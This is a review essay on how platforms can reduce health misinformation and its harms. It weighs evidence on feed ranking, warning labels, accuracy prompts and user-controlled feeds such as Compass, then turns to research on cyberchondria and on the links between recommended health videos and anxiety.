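The clearest evidence that hiding toxic content can reduce use of a platform comes from *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues, 2022). In the study, 742 people installed a browser extension that hid toxic posts and comments from some of them on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. In an article for ProMarket, one of the researchers reports that those users spent about 9% less time a day on Facebook and saw and clicked fewer advertisements, though they made up part of the time on other sites, such as Reddit. In a companion survey experiment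 with 4,120 people, greater toxicity made respondents 18% more likely to open a post's comments, but some of the posts also made them worse off, judging by how much money they wanted before reading more like them. Losing that time therefore hurts the platform but doesn't necessarily hurt the user.

Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, found no sign that filtering drove people away from Nextdoor, a network for neighbours. They ran two trials with 100,000 users each, enough to detect very small effects. The first hid offensive comments only after somebody had reported them, which cut views of them by just 12%. The second scored posts and comments as soon as people wrote them and cut views of offensive posts by 95%. The researchers detected no change in either trial in how often people visited, how much they read or how much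 they posted.

The thresholds probably explain much of the difference. The browser extension hid anything that scored 0.2 or more for toxicity, while Nextdoor's second trial used a cut-off of 0.7 on its own scale from 0 to 1. Offensive content was also rare on Nextdoor. Before the first trial, less than 1% of the comments its participants viewed had been reported as offensive. A platform is unlikely to lose many users by removing a tiny part of the feed.

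*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to test five new feed rankings on 9,386 people for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Some rankings raised constructive posts, and others replaced political posts or added news from credible sources. On average, people spent 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. Political hostility fell slightly. However, participants reported somewhat more negative experiences, so stable use doesn't prove that people liked the change. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants could still use the ordinary feeds on their phones.

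In a more encouraging 2026 experiment on Bluesky, William Brady and colleagues randomly gave 2,000 politically affiliated US users one of three feeds for eight weeks around the same election, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement and another showed the newest first. The third demoted the most prolific posters and posts likely to be toxic, and favoured posts likely to lead to constructive dialogue. Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement-based one increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. The third feed showed less toxic content than the engagement-based one, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more.

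Brady concludes that platforms can improve a feed without necessarily making it less enjoyable, and the experiment supports this for politics. It is less clear whether this holds for health, because people recognise hostility more easily than a false cure. Bluesky's users also lean left, and enjoyment over eight weeks doesn't show whether users will stay for a year.

Cruder changes to ranking reduce use much more. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, describes an experiment with 8 million users of a TikTok-like platform in India, some of whom received random posts instead of a personalised feed. Their exposure to toxic posts fell by 27%, but their use of the platform fell by 35%. Users who would otherwise have seen the fewest toxic posts saw more of them, about 13 instead of 10, because personalisation had been keeping such posts out of their feeds. Tech Policy Press' *What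 Can We Learn From the First Studies* describes research on Facebook in which a chronological feed led users to like their content less, see more untrustworthy content and spend much less time on the site. Turning off personalisation would also be a poor way to protect people from bad health advice, since someone who never watches videos about miracle cures would start to see them.

These experiments used different platforms and measures, so they can't show exactly how much usage falls for a given reduction in misleading content. The drop seems to depend on how much of the feed changes and how abruptly. Facebook's two "bad for the world" experiments are the best evidence for this, because the company varied the strength of demotion on one platform with one kind of classifier. Moderate demotion of misleading health videos would probably reduce average usage of a large platform very little,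 since such videos are a small part of most people's feeds. Usage would fall more among people who watch many of them, who are also the people the change is meant to help.

YouTube is the only platform here that has published figures on demoting misinformation itself. It began doing so in 2019 and reports that US watch time then fell by 70% for "borderline" videos it recommended from channels people didn't subscribe to. "Borderline" is YouTube's term for content that comes close to breaking its rules, including false cancer cures. YouTube also reports that demoting salacious or tabloid-style videos raised total watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months, but it doesn't report how demoting misinformation affected total watch time.

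The 70% drop seems to conflict with the audit by Tomlein and colleagues, in which vaccine recommendations had worsened since 2019. Both could be true, because YouTube's figure covers all US viewers and every borderline subject, while the audit tested accounts that had watched anti-vaccine videos. Demotion may work well for casual viewers but poorly for people who regularly watch such videos.

### Promoting reliable sources

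A platform can promote good videos instead of demoting bad ones, by adding a bonus for sources it considers authoritative. In the back-pain example with λ at 0, a bonus of 0.2 raises the doctor's explainer to 0.85 and puts it first. But the remedy stays at 0.80, ahead of the patient's story at 0.70, because the bonus doesn't separate misleading videos from honest ones by people without credentials.

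YouTube gives authoritative videos a boost of this kind in recommendations on news and information. On its help page, it also describes a shelf of videos from high-quality sources that can appear in search results for a medical condition, and another for emergencies such as choking or a heart attack that may appear at the top of the results. Panels beneath some health videos tell viewers about the source. YouTube first offered these health features to organisations such as hospitals and public health departments. Olsen reports in *YouTube expands credible health information labels to providers* that licensed professionals can now apply too, which makes HealthDay's finding about doctors' videos more of a concern.

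The shelves help someone who searches for "slipped disc", but not the woman with the sore back who is scrolling through recommendations, because the features are triggered only by a current health search or the health video she is watching, not by her viewing history. She can still see a panel once she opens a video, but it only labels the video and doesn't change the ranking.

There is very little independent evidence on whether the shelves change what people watch or believe. YouTube's description gives no figures for how many people choose a video from them. When the features were new, some experts told Scientific American that placing official bodies more prominently might not lead people to watch more accurate videos, partly because people may not go to YouTube to hear from scientists. That doubt is reasonable, since putting a hospital's video on a shelf doesn't make it more appealing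 than a video about a remedy next to it.

The Integrity Institute recommends mixing authoritative content into people's feeds on subjects they already follow, which would reach those who never search for it. The closest field test is one of the five rankings in Stray and colleagues' experiment. That ranking added posts from 95 credible news sources, matched to each person's interests, and reduced political hostility. Across all five rankings, people did not become better informed about the news, but only this one was designed to inform them, so the combined result could hide a modest gain. An equivalent health experiment would add a physiotherapist's videos to the feeds of people who watch videos about miracle cures for back pain, then ask them a few weeks later what they believe about treating it.

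## Do reminders, warnings and reflective nudges work?

A platform can also try to change what people do with the videos they see without changing the ranking. A reminder is a short message that draws attention to accuracy, a source or time spent. A reflective nudge prompts users to pause and judge the content, or consider what they want, before continuing. Both leave the choice to the user, and many don't require anyone to decide whether a particular video is true.

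| When it acts | Example | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Before viewing | A label on the source, or a warning screen that the user has to tap through | Fewer people watch the video or believe it |
| Before sharing | A reminder about accuracy, or a pause with a "share anyway" button | Fewer people pass it on |
| During a session | A question about whether the user wants more videos like this one | The feed itself changes |
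| When choosing whom to follow | An advertisement for a reliable account | Better posts appear in the feed later |

Achieving one of these aims may do little for the others. If the woman with the sore back decides not to share the slipped-disc video, she has still watched it and may still try the diet.

### Labels and warning screens

Warning labels and fact-checks reduce belief in false stories, but often only modestly, according to research summarised in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025). People often keep drawing conclusions from the original claim even after a well-designed correction. For example, someone who accepts that a diet can't heal a slipped disc may still avoid the foods the diet forbids.

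True-or-false labels also fit health content badly. Tang, Koenig and Sergeeva (2023) point out in *Towards User Empowerment* that much of it consists of personal stories. A man who says his back improved after he changed his diet may be telling the truth, and he could take a "false" label as a personal attack. They suggest highlighting only the claim in a story that is wrong.

In *Who Knows?*, Tang, Lenzini and colleagues (2024) interviewed 22 students and employees of a European university about three hypothetical cases, including one in which a patient's post about an unproven treatment is removed. Participants compared and ranked measures that platforms already use. Most liked warning labels and pop-ups, and many accepted blurring a post or lowering it in the feed. Deletion was unpopular, partly because people who had already seen the post would never find out that it was wrong. Many thought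 nudges were manipulative but acceptable for health, where bad advice can be fatal.

One objection to warnings is that they backfire through reactance, the discomfort people feel when something threatens their freedom, which can push them to do the opposite. Tang and colleagues found little sign of reactance in these answers, except in response to permanent deletion. But no platform had labelled or removed the participants' own posts. The participants were also people at a university who regard science as the main source of credible health information, and such people are not the most likely to resent a warning. A parent who distrusts health authorities might react differently.

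The participants did find fault with current labels. They expected a "See why" link to lead to the evidence against that particular post, but it often led to the platform's general rules. Three said that a warning offers no alternative to the bad advice, so people will turn to an equally doubtful source that nobody has flagged yet. The advice to "talk to your doctor" helps only people who can get to a doctor and afford the visit.

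Most misleading posts also carry no label. Tang and colleagues cite findings that only 16% of health misinformation on Facebook had a warning, and that about 70% of misleading COVID-19 content in Spanish and Italian had none, compared with 29% in English. These gaps could do harm if users assume that somebody has checked the unlabelled posts. A small effect on unlabelled posts can cancel a much larger one on labelled posts. As an invented example, suppose a label lowers belief in a post by 10 percentage points, but labels elsewhere raise belief in each unlabelled misleading post by 2 points. If 16 of every 100 misleading posts are labelled, belief falls by a total of 160 points across those 16 and rises by 168 across the other 84.

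Labels could also make people more sceptical of information in general. *Evaluation Metrics for Misinformation Warning Interventions* (2025) cites research in which prominent interventions reduced false beliefs but increased scepticism. This matters for health because a person who stops trusting sound advice about vaccines may skip a vaccine they need.

Prebunking avoids the problem of coverage by teaching people about misleading techniques before they encounter them. Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026), in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, tested this on Instagram and report an effect that lasted five months, though the study was not about health. It is less clear whether prebunking changes what people share. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates the effect on Twitter of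 the best result from an earlier YouTube trial, roughly equivalent to raising a success rate from 50% to 56.5%. The predicted effect was small, even on the generous assumption that the lesson carries over fully to sharing and lasts a month. The simulation also assumes that users see as much misinformation as before, since prebunking doesn't change the ranking.

### Why people share what they could recognise as false

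Accuracy reminders are based on the theory that social media distracts people from considering whether a post is true. In *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues (2020) argue that most people want to share accurate information and can often tell true from false. They argue that people on social media instead think about how many likes a post will get, or get out of the habit of considering accuracy because the feed mixes news with baby photos and animal videos.

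Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, describe a model in which limited attention affects what people choose to share. A simplified version of the idea is

V = s + a × v

Here s is the appeal of sharing a post for reasons other than accuracy, v is how much its apparent truth or falsehood matters to the person, and a is how much attention they give to accuracy, from 0 to 1. They share the post if V is above zero. Suppose a joke remedy has an s of 1 and a v of −2, because the person would realize it is false if they thought about it. With a at 0.2, V is 0.6 and they share it. If a reminder raises a to 0.8, V falls to −0.6 and they don't.

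For someone who believes the remedy works, v might be +2, and the same reminder would then raise V from 1.4 to 2.6. On this theory, reminders reduce the sharing of falsehoods only when people can recognise them as false.

Pennycook and colleagues tested the theory in March 2020. In the first study, 853 US adults saw 15 true and 15 false headlines about COVID-19. Some said whether each headline was accurate, and the others said whether they would share it. Answers to true and false headlines differed by 0.66 standard deviations in the group judging accuracy, but by only 0.12 in the group deciding what to share. About a third more people were willing to share the false headlines than thought them accurate.

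The second study tested an accuracy reminder on 856 other adults. Half of them first rated the accuracy of one headline unrelated to COVID-19, and then everyone said how likely they were to share the same 30 headlines. Sharing discernment, the difference between people's willingness to share true headlines and false ones, was 0.05 standard deviations without the reminder and 0.14 with it, or 2.8 times as large.

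Discernment nearly tripled from a starting point close to zero, so it rose by only about 0.04 on a 0-to-1 scale of willingness to share. Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021) point out in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?* that the original team had expected the reminder to make people share fewer false headlines, but the improvement came from greater willingness to share true ones.

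### Replications and pooled results

Roozenbeek and colleagues repeated the second study with a few updated headlines. Their first 701 participants showed no effect. After they added another 882, discernment was 1.4 times as high in the reminder group, and they estimated the effect at about half its original size. This time people became slightly less willing to share false headlines (an average of 2.89 instead of 3.04 on a six-point scale). The evidence is weak because they collected more data after finding no effect and did not correct the final test for having tested the data twice.

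Pennycook and Rand (2022) give a more reliable estimate in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, which pools all 20 experiments their group ran between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. Reminders lowered willingness to share false headlines by 10%, from about 0.34 to 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and did not detectably change it for true ones. The effect was similar for headlines about politics and COVID-19. Rating one headline reduced willingness to share false headlines by 8%, and combining that task with other reminders reduced it by 16.5%, though these figures come from different experiments.

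The researchers pooled their own work, which might seem a reason for doubt, but they included their unpublished experiments and analysed all 20 in the same way. *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*, a later paper by Martel, Rathje and colleagues, brought together Pennycook, Rand and critics such as van der Linden, who had worked on the replication. The team analysed 21 experiments in 70 different ways, and reminders improved discernment every time.

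Most survey experiments show people far more falsehoods than a normal feed would. That could exaggerate the benefit of nudges, but *Nudge-based misinformation interventions are effective in information environments with low misinformation prevalence* offers some evidence that a nudge still works when false posts are rare. A bigger weakness is that participants knew they were in a study and only said what they would share.

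### What happened on Facebook and Twitter

Lin and Pennycook (2024), in *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*, report two trials that measured real sharing. In the first, researchers at Meta randomly divided 33 million Facebook users into groups. Over three weeks, users in the treatment groups saw an average of 3.2 accuracy reminders in place of ordinary advertisements. The reminders were tips for thinking critically before sharing, a nine-second video, or a message that most Americans value accurate news. The researchers counted a post as misinformation if fact-checkers, a panel of users or Facebook's classifier had flagged it.

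Only 6.5% of the users had shared any misinformation in the week before the trial. Among them, the first reminder reduced the proportion who shared some in the next hour by 2.6% in relative terms, or about six people in every 10,000. The researchers detected no effect over the whole three weeks.

The second trial tested whether more frequent reminders would work better. About 76,000 Twitter users took part, and the treatment group saw around three reminders a day for at least eight days. Among active users who had recently shared low-quality content, the probability of sharing more of it fell by 3.7% to 6.3%. In this trial, posts were judged only by the websites they linked to. One of its groups was mostly Canadians who had used hashtags associated with an anti-vaccination protest, but neither trial was specifically about health.

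The Twitter researchers made 50 different videos to stop people from getting used to the reminders. Habituation is a reasonable worry, since an effect that fades within hours needs frequent reminders, which people learn to scroll past. The varied reminders ran for eight days, which is too short to show what would happen after a year. Pennycook and Rand list both persistence and habituation as questions that need more research.

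In the Facebook trial, the reminders did not detectably reduce the sharing of other posts. This is encouraging for a company worried about engagement, but the trial did not measure whether people found the reminders annoying. A platform that showed three reminders a day would also give up a good deal of advertising space.

For health, I would expect the effect to be smaller than these figures suggest, because people believe much of the misleading content they share.

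Both Pennycook and colleagues and Roozenbeek and colleagues found that reminders worked best against headlines that people already considered implausible. The *Chicago Tribune* headline about the doctor's death was misleading but true, so a reader reminded to think about accuracy would still accept it. Tang and colleagues cite research that people often share health information to help others, but often share political falsehoods out of partisanship or for enjoyment. A mother who sends her daughter a remedy may already have thought hard about whether it works and concluded that it does.

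### TikTok's pause before sharing

TikTok's prompt is more specific, because it appears only on videos that fact-checkers have already reviewed. According to Gizmodo, TikTok sends suspect videos to fact-checking organisations and removes those they clearly debunk. If they can't reach a conclusion, TikTok adds a warning label, which the video's creator can't appeal. A viewer who tries to share the video then sees a second message and must choose between "cancel" and "share anyway".

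TikTok (2021) announced that in a test of this approach, viewers shared flagged videos at a 24% lower rate, and likes fell by 7%. Irrational Labs' *How behavioral science reduced the spread of misinformation on TikTok* gives the same 24% figure, but this isn't independent confirmation because the consulting firm designed the prompts with TikTok. The reduction is relative, so if 100 viewers would have shared a flagged video without the prompts, about 76 still did.

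The fall in shares on TikTok is about nine times the size of the one on Facebook, probably because TikTok's message was about the specific video and interrupted people as they were about to share it, while Facebook's users saw a general reminder up to an hour earlier. TikTok didn't interrupt people when they liked a video, so the smaller fall in likes suggests that the pause had more effect than the label.

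However, the prompt affects only flagged videos. On Facebook, 16% of health misinformation reportedly carried a warning. If TikTok flagged the same proportion of misleading health videos, and people would otherwise share flagged and unflagged videos equally often, a 24% fall in shares of flagged videos would reduce total sharing of misleading health videos by about 4%, which is close to the effect of the general reminders on Twitter.

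Engadget reports that TikTok also keeps flagged videos out of other users' For You feeds. Because a video gets most of its audience through those feeds, this restriction probably prevents many more views than the pop-up does. The 24% figure doesn't include the restriction's effect.

### Advertisements for better accounts

A different approach is to add reliable sources to the feeds of people who follow unreliable ones. Kurek, Budak and colleagues tested this on X in February 2025 (*Follow Nudges without Budges*, 2025). They showed advertisements to samples of US followers of five popular accounts that had spread false health stories. Each advertisement asked people to follow either the CDC or Those Nerdy Girls, a team of women scientists who explain health research. The message was either neutral or persuasive, and the persuasive version invited people to break out of their information bubble.

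| Account and message | Times shown | Clicks | Click rate | New follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC, neutral | 6,806 | 64 | 0.94% | Unknown |
| CDC, persuasive | 7,305 | 114 | 1.56% | Unknown |
| Those Nerdy Girls, neutral | 7,075 | 59 | 0.83% | 2 |
| Those Nerdy Girls, persuasive | 7,396 | 59 | 0.80% | 1 |

The two advertisements for Those Nerdy Girls cost $492 and gained three followers, or about $164 per follower. The persuasive message for the CDC did significantly better than the other three, but still drew few clicks.

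Kurek and colleagues could count follows only for Those Nerdy Girls, because X had restricted researchers' access to follower lists and the CDC declined to share its own. The paper's claim that follow networks didn't change is therefore uncertain for the CDC. But even if all 178 clicks had led to a follow, that would be only 1.3% of the times the CDC advertisements appeared. The total of 28,582 counts views rather than people, since X doesn't report how many different users saw an advertisement.

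The low click rate is weak evidence that followers of misinformation are unusually closed to better sources. The rate is about average for advertising on X, and the experiment included no ordinary users for comparison. The experiment also lacked a control group that saw no advertisement, and it didn't measure what people later saw in their feeds, what they believed or how they felt about the platform.

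A follow-up survey of 400 X users who distrusted vaccines or science suggests some reasons. Many said they rarely act on advertisements. Respondents tended to reject the CDC because they knew and disliked it, and Those Nerdy Girls because they had never heard of them. A platform can avoid some of these obstacles by placing reliable posts in the feed, as in the ranking that Stray and colleagues tested with credible news, so that users don't have to click "follow".

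### Compass and reflection inside the feed

Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) built Compass, a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that asks people what they want while they scroll and changes the feed to match. They built it because people rarely return to a settings page once they have filled it in. The interviews that Popowski and colleagues tested also help people describe a feed, but Compass keeps asking as they watch.

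A Compass user begins by naming something to see more of or avoid, such as "scientific fun facts" or "video games". An AI model expands this into a short list of matching kinds of video. When it is unclear whether an upcoming video matches, Compass prompts the user to say whether it does and updates the list based on the answer. It also responds to behaviour. For example, if someone watches several gaming clips and then dislikes one, Compass offers to add "video games" to the things to avoid. From time to time, it summarises what the user has watched and suggests new preferences.

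The answers alter the feed in three ways:

1. Compass removes videos that match an "avoid" preference before the user reaches them.
2. If fewer than 6% of the videos in the past 48 hours match a "see more" preference, it searches for matching videos and plays and likes them in a background tab, so that YouTube's recommender will suggest more of them.
3. If YouTube responds too slowly, Compass inserts a matching video into the feed directly.

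Barua and colleagues tested Compass on 15 people recruited through personal contacts. Eight used the full system, and seven used a simpler version that changed the feed when they entered a preference but left later adjustments to them. Each person had up to five half-hour sessions over ten days.

| Average per participant | Compass | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Changes made to existing preferences | 11.5 | 0.14 |
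| Videos matching a "see more" preference | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Rating of control over the feed | 5.28 | 4.19 |
| Usability score out of 100 | 84.1 | 83.2 |

The first four differences were statistically significant. The similar usability scores suggest that the questions didn't make Compass annoying to use, at least for ten days. Users of the full system also gave higher ratings for time well spent, the closest measure here to satisfaction, but with so few people the difference could easily be due to chance.

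Compass inserted 107 matching videos itself, which accounts for part of the improvement in the feed. There was no significant difference for "avoid" preferences, which a person would need to remove miracle cures from their feed. Barua and colleagues call the results suggestive.

The study was not about health and did not measure whether the videos were accurate. Compass evaluates a video using its title, description and similar data, plus three still images, but does not analyse what the speaker says. If the woman with the sore back asked for more videos about back pain, Compass could show her both the physiotherapist and the man with the slipped-disc diet. She could ask to avoid miracle cures, but Compass would miss those that look like ordinary medical advice.

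### Why a changed feed may last longer

An accuracy reminder depends on the user's attention, which soon moves on, while a stored preference keeps working after the user has forgotten it. Suppose someone's feed includes five miracle-cure videos a day. A reminder might make them doubt the next one, but five more will appear the next day. If they ask to avoid such videos and the software recognises four out of five, they will see one a day until they change the setting.

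The trials are consistent with this reasoning, though none compared the two approaches directly. The effect on Facebook was measurable for an hour but not over three weeks. Compass users' feeds matched their wishes well from the first session and continued to do so. One user of the simpler version forgot it existed, calling it "out of sight, out of mind".

A changed feed needs upkeep because the recommender keeps learning from what people watch. Compass had to run an average of 21.5 rounds of background viewing per person to maintain the changes. A platform could do this more simply by adding the user's stated wishes to the ranking score, much as some companies add predicted survey answers.

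Visible results may also reduce habituation. Compass users clicked "like" and "dislike" more often than users of the simpler version, and Barua and colleagues think this is because users could see the effect of their clicks. Users also became less likely to reject Compass's prompts over the sessions, probably because its suggestions improved. Ten days is too short to know whether this would last once the novelty wore off.

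A longer-lasting effect isn't always better. If a parent who distrusts vaccines asked for more anti-vaccine videos, the system would keep recommending them, whereas an accuracy reminder at least wouldn't add any to the feed.

### Who has to do the work

All these measures rely on users to act differently, while the company's ranking can keep rewarding misleading posts. A reminder that appears a few times a week competes with the likes and comments people receive whenever they post. *From Likes to Trusts* (Ceylan and Wood, 2026) identifies these rewards as a strong influence on what users do.

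Checking health claims is also hard work. One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees said that nobody will read a long research paper in language they can't understand, so a simple misleading advertisement will reach far more people. Another described people so desperate for a cure that they try remedies they know are unreliable. They would learn nothing new from a reminder to think about accuracy.

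Most of the interviewees thought that platforms and users share the responsibility, which seems right. Reminders are easy enough to add that they are worth using even if they prevent only a few percent of misleading shares. The objection to reminders applies mainly to a company that uses them instead of changing its ranking. TikTok added reminders to videos its fact-checkers couldn't verify and also changed how it ranked those videos.

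## Does recommended health content make people anxious?

Health videos can mislead people, and even accurate ones can worry them. Some worry is useful because it sends people to a doctor when they need one. Health anxiety is worry out of proportion to the actual risk, and its severe form used to be called hypochondria. According to *Relationship between Health-Anxiety and Cyberchondria*, the American psychiatric manual DSM-5 splits that diagnosis into somatic symptom disorder, for people who also have physical symptoms, and illness anxiety disorder, for those who don't.

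Cyberchondria is repeated or excessive online health searching that increases a person's distress but continues anyway. Journalists coined the word, and neither DSM-5 nor the World Health Organization's classification of diseases lists it as a mental disorder, as *The Doctor Is In(ternet)* points out.

Researchers use questionnaires to measure health anxiety and related behavior and beliefs. The Short Health Anxiety Inventory measures how much people worry about their health. *Conceptualizations of Cyberchondria and Relations to the Anxiety Spectrum* (Schenkel, Jungmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the Cyberchondria Severity Scale, which has 33 questions about how often people repeat a search, how upset searching makes them, whether it interrupts other activities, whether it makes them want reassurance from a doctor, and whether they trust their own research over the doctor's. A third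 questionnaire, the MCQ-HA, covers beliefs about worry, such as the belief that one can't control it, which someone can hold without being very worried at the moment.

Cyberchondria works as a loop. Suppose the woman with the sore back wonders whether the pain means something serious, so she looks it up and reads about spinal tumours. Either this frightens her more and she keeps searching, or she finds a page saying that most back pain passes and feels better until the next twinge, when she searches again.

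Researchers disagree about whether searching for health information relieves anxiety. Schenkel and colleagues describe one account in which searching raises anxiety straight away, and another in which it brings brief relief that teaches the person to search again. They favour a version of the second, in which relief comes only some of the time. Unpredictable rewards make habits hard to break, as with slot machines. If this account is right, a calming video can sustain the habit of searching as effectively as a frightening one.

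### From a headache to a brain tumour

The best-known evidence on how worry escalates online is about web search. In *Cyberchondria*, White and Horvitz first looked at what a worried person would find. For three common symptoms, they counted how often web pages mentioned each of three possible causes, one of them serious. They compared a random sample of 40 million pages, the top ten results from a general search engine, and the top ten results from a specialist health site.

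| Symptom and serious cause | Share of mentions, random pages | Share, general search | Share, health site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache, brain tumour | 3% | 26% | 0% |
| Muscle twitches, motor neurone disease | 7% | 50% | 0% |
| Chest pain, heart attack | 15% | 37% | 10% |

Only about one American in 10,000 develops a brain tumour in a given year, so even 3% greatly overstates the chance that a headache signals one. Readers may well take these proportions seriously. In White and Horvitz's survey of 515 Microsoft employees, about three quarters said they had at least once taken the order of search results to show how likely each illness was.

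The researchers then examined 11 months of browsing records from people who had agreed to share them. In 11,158 sessions, someone searched for one of 12 common symptoms. In 5.3% of these sessions, the person went on to search for a serious illness or use more serious words, which White and Horvitz call escalation. In 7.4%, the person moved to a harmless explanation, such as caffeine withdrawal. The software detected neither in the other 87.3%.

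However, the software missed a lot. When the researchers read 250 of the unchanged sessions themselves, 31% involved a serious illness and 18% a harmless cause. Applying those rates to all the unchanged sessions puts serious illnesses in about a third of all sessions and harmless causes in about a quarter, reversing the software's ranking. But this larger count includes sessions in which the person searched for the illness before the symptom, so not all of them show growing worry.

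Escalation also depended on the person. Of the 700 people whose search sessions moved towards either serious illnesses or harmless causes, only 21 had sessions of both kinds. The rest always moved in the same direction, though most of them had few such sessions.

Browsing records show what people looked for, not how they felt, and some of these people may just have been curious. Schenkel and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment by Singh and Brown that measured anxiety. Participants whose searches escalated ended up more anxious than those whose searches didn't, whatever their level of health anxiety beforehand. The most health-anxious participants were also more likely to escalate. The participants' own searches apparently determined who escalated, so some of the difference in anxiety could come from what they were already thinking about.

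White and Horvitz also suspected that clicks from anxious people were affecting the ranking. If worried people click on "brain tumour" more than on "caffeine", a search engine that learns from clicks will rank the tumour pages higher for everyone. Philipp and White (2014), in *Interactions between Health Searchers and Search Engines*, later found part of this pattern in the records of 190,000 people who had searched for headaches. Those who seemed more concerned beforehand received more alarming results and chose more alarming pages from them. This was partly due to how they worded their searches, since "severe headache" and "bad headache" return different pages. The researchers judged concern mainly by how much medical searching someone had done, which could also reflect a recent visit to the doctor.

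### When the feed raises the subject

A worried person can choose not to search, or can stop searching once they find an answer. They have much less control over what a feed shows them, and the feed has no natural end.

In-Mind's *Social media use towards self-diagnosing and health anxiety* explains that recommender systems count lingering as interest, even if the viewer has frozen in fear at a video about the early signs of a tumour. In the TikTok audit of January 2026, accounts that lingered on mental health videos soon received many more of them. Those accounts were software and couldn't worry, so the audit shows only that lingering brings more of the same content. Evidence from people is needed to show whether that content also makes them linger longer.

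An analysis of almost 16,000 TikTok comments, described in In-Mind, found that self-diagnosis was a typical response to videos about mental illness. One viewer wrote, "I never thought I was bipolar until this video". The analysis leaves out viewers who didn't comment, and people who recognise their symptoms may feel relieved rather than anxious. Even so, this viewer came to suspect an illness without asking about one, which rarely happens with a search engine.

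The standard questionnaire, the Cyberchondria Severity Scale, is poorly suited to feeds for the same reason. Most of it is about searching, and someone whose feed shows them ten symptom videos a day may have no need to search. That person could score low on cyberchondria and still be very frightened.

### Slipped discs in Luoyang

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied recommended videos, anxiety and recovery in *The impact of algorithm-driven exposure to disease-related short videos on rehabilitation outcomes*. They recruited 213 outpatients with a slipped disc at a hospital in Luoyang, China, and telephoned them six months later. Patients estimated how long they spent each day watching videos about spinal conditions. They also recalled how often their feeds had recommended four kinds of video in the past week: medical education, other patients' stories, marketing, and warnings about complications,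 surgery or delayed treatment.

| Daily viewing of spine videos | Patients | MCQ-HA score, start and six months | Back function out of 29, start and six months | No improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 57 | 20.7, 20.4 | 23.1, 23.2 | 42% |
| 30 to 60 minutes | 76 | 20.2, 20.6 | 22.7, 22.0 | 53% |
| Over 60 minutes | 80 | 21.4, 24.1 | 23.2, 21.1 | 71% |

Patients who reported seeing more warning videos tended to have larger rises in their anxiety score (a correlation of 0.34) and larger falls in back function (−0.33). A correlation of 0.34 means that one measure accounts for about 12% of the variation in the other. The other three kinds of video had no clear link to either outcome.

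Tong and colleagues then estimated how much of the link between viewing and poorer function ran through anxiety. This is a mediation analysis, which splits a total effect into a direct part and a part that passes through a third variable:

total effect = direct effect + indirect effect

The coefficient linking viewing time to function was −0.031, made up of a direct part of −0.026 and an indirect part, through anxiety, of −0.005. The indirect part was therefore about 16% of the total. For warning videos it was about 21% (0.172 of 0.827). If viewing time is in minutes, as the other results suggest, an extra hour a day is associated with a loss of about 1.9 points of function, of which about 0.3 is indirect, through anxiety.

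The word "effect" is too strong for this study, because nobody assigned patients to watch more or fewer videos, and patients whose backs were getting worse had good reason to watch more. The three groups had similar function at the start, and the researchers adjusted for that along with age, education and several other differences. This makes it less likely that worse function at the start explains the results, but it can't rule out that some patients were already heading for a slower recovery. Anxiety and function also changed over the same six months, so back pain may have caused the anxiety.

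The measurements also have problems. They rely on patients' memory of a single week to represent six months of recommendations. The MCQ-HA measures beliefs about worry, and *Relationship between Health-Anxiety and Cyberchondria* treats those beliefs as separate from health anxiety. The function score is based partly on clinical signs, which are hard to check over the telephone.

A more basic doubt is whether the main result runs in the direction reported. The questionnaire coded exposure from 1 ("almost every day") to 4 ("almost never"), and the paper doesn't mention reversing the scores. Without reversal, a positive correlation would mean that patients who saw *fewer* warning videos had the larger rise in anxiety. Tong and colleagues interpret it the other way, so they probably did reverse the scores, but the finding depends on their having done so. Several regression coefficients also lie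 outside their own confidence intervals, such as −0.31 with an interval from −1.11 to −0.44. The most likely explanation is that the coefficients and the intervals are in different units, in which case the paper is wrong to describe the coefficients as points on the scales.

The coding problem does not affect the results for viewing time, because patients reported it in hours and minutes. These results reasonably suggest that heavy viewing was associated with poor recovery in these patients, but they are weak evidence that the videos caused either the worry or the poor recovery.

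### Other studies that link health content and worry

*The impact of health information exposure frequency on youth sleep quality* reports much stronger links, which are a reason to trust it less. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 500 people in China aged 18 to 35. How often they came across recommended health information had a correlation of 0.94 with their "information anxiety", a feeling of being overwhelmed by that information. Information anxiety correlated equally strongly with poor sleep.

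Correlations that high rarely occur between separate psychological traits. The first two scales had only three questions each, and Chen and colleagues' own check suggests that the scales barely differ. The check compares how closely answers agree across two scales with how closely they agree within each one. A result near 1 means the scales can't be told apart. The result here was 0.99, above the usual limit of 0.90. The text and the table also contradict each other on whether women or men slept worse. The survey shows little more than that people who gave high answers to one set of questions gave high answers to the others.

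The pooled correlation between cyberchondria and health anxiety is more robust. Schenkel and colleagues estimated it at 0.63 from seven studies with 3,069 participants, and an earlier analysis of ten studies found 0.62. But part of the link exists by definition, because the cyberchondria scale includes questions about distress. The correlation also can't show whether searching makes people anxious or anxious people search more, and it isn't direct evidence about feeds.

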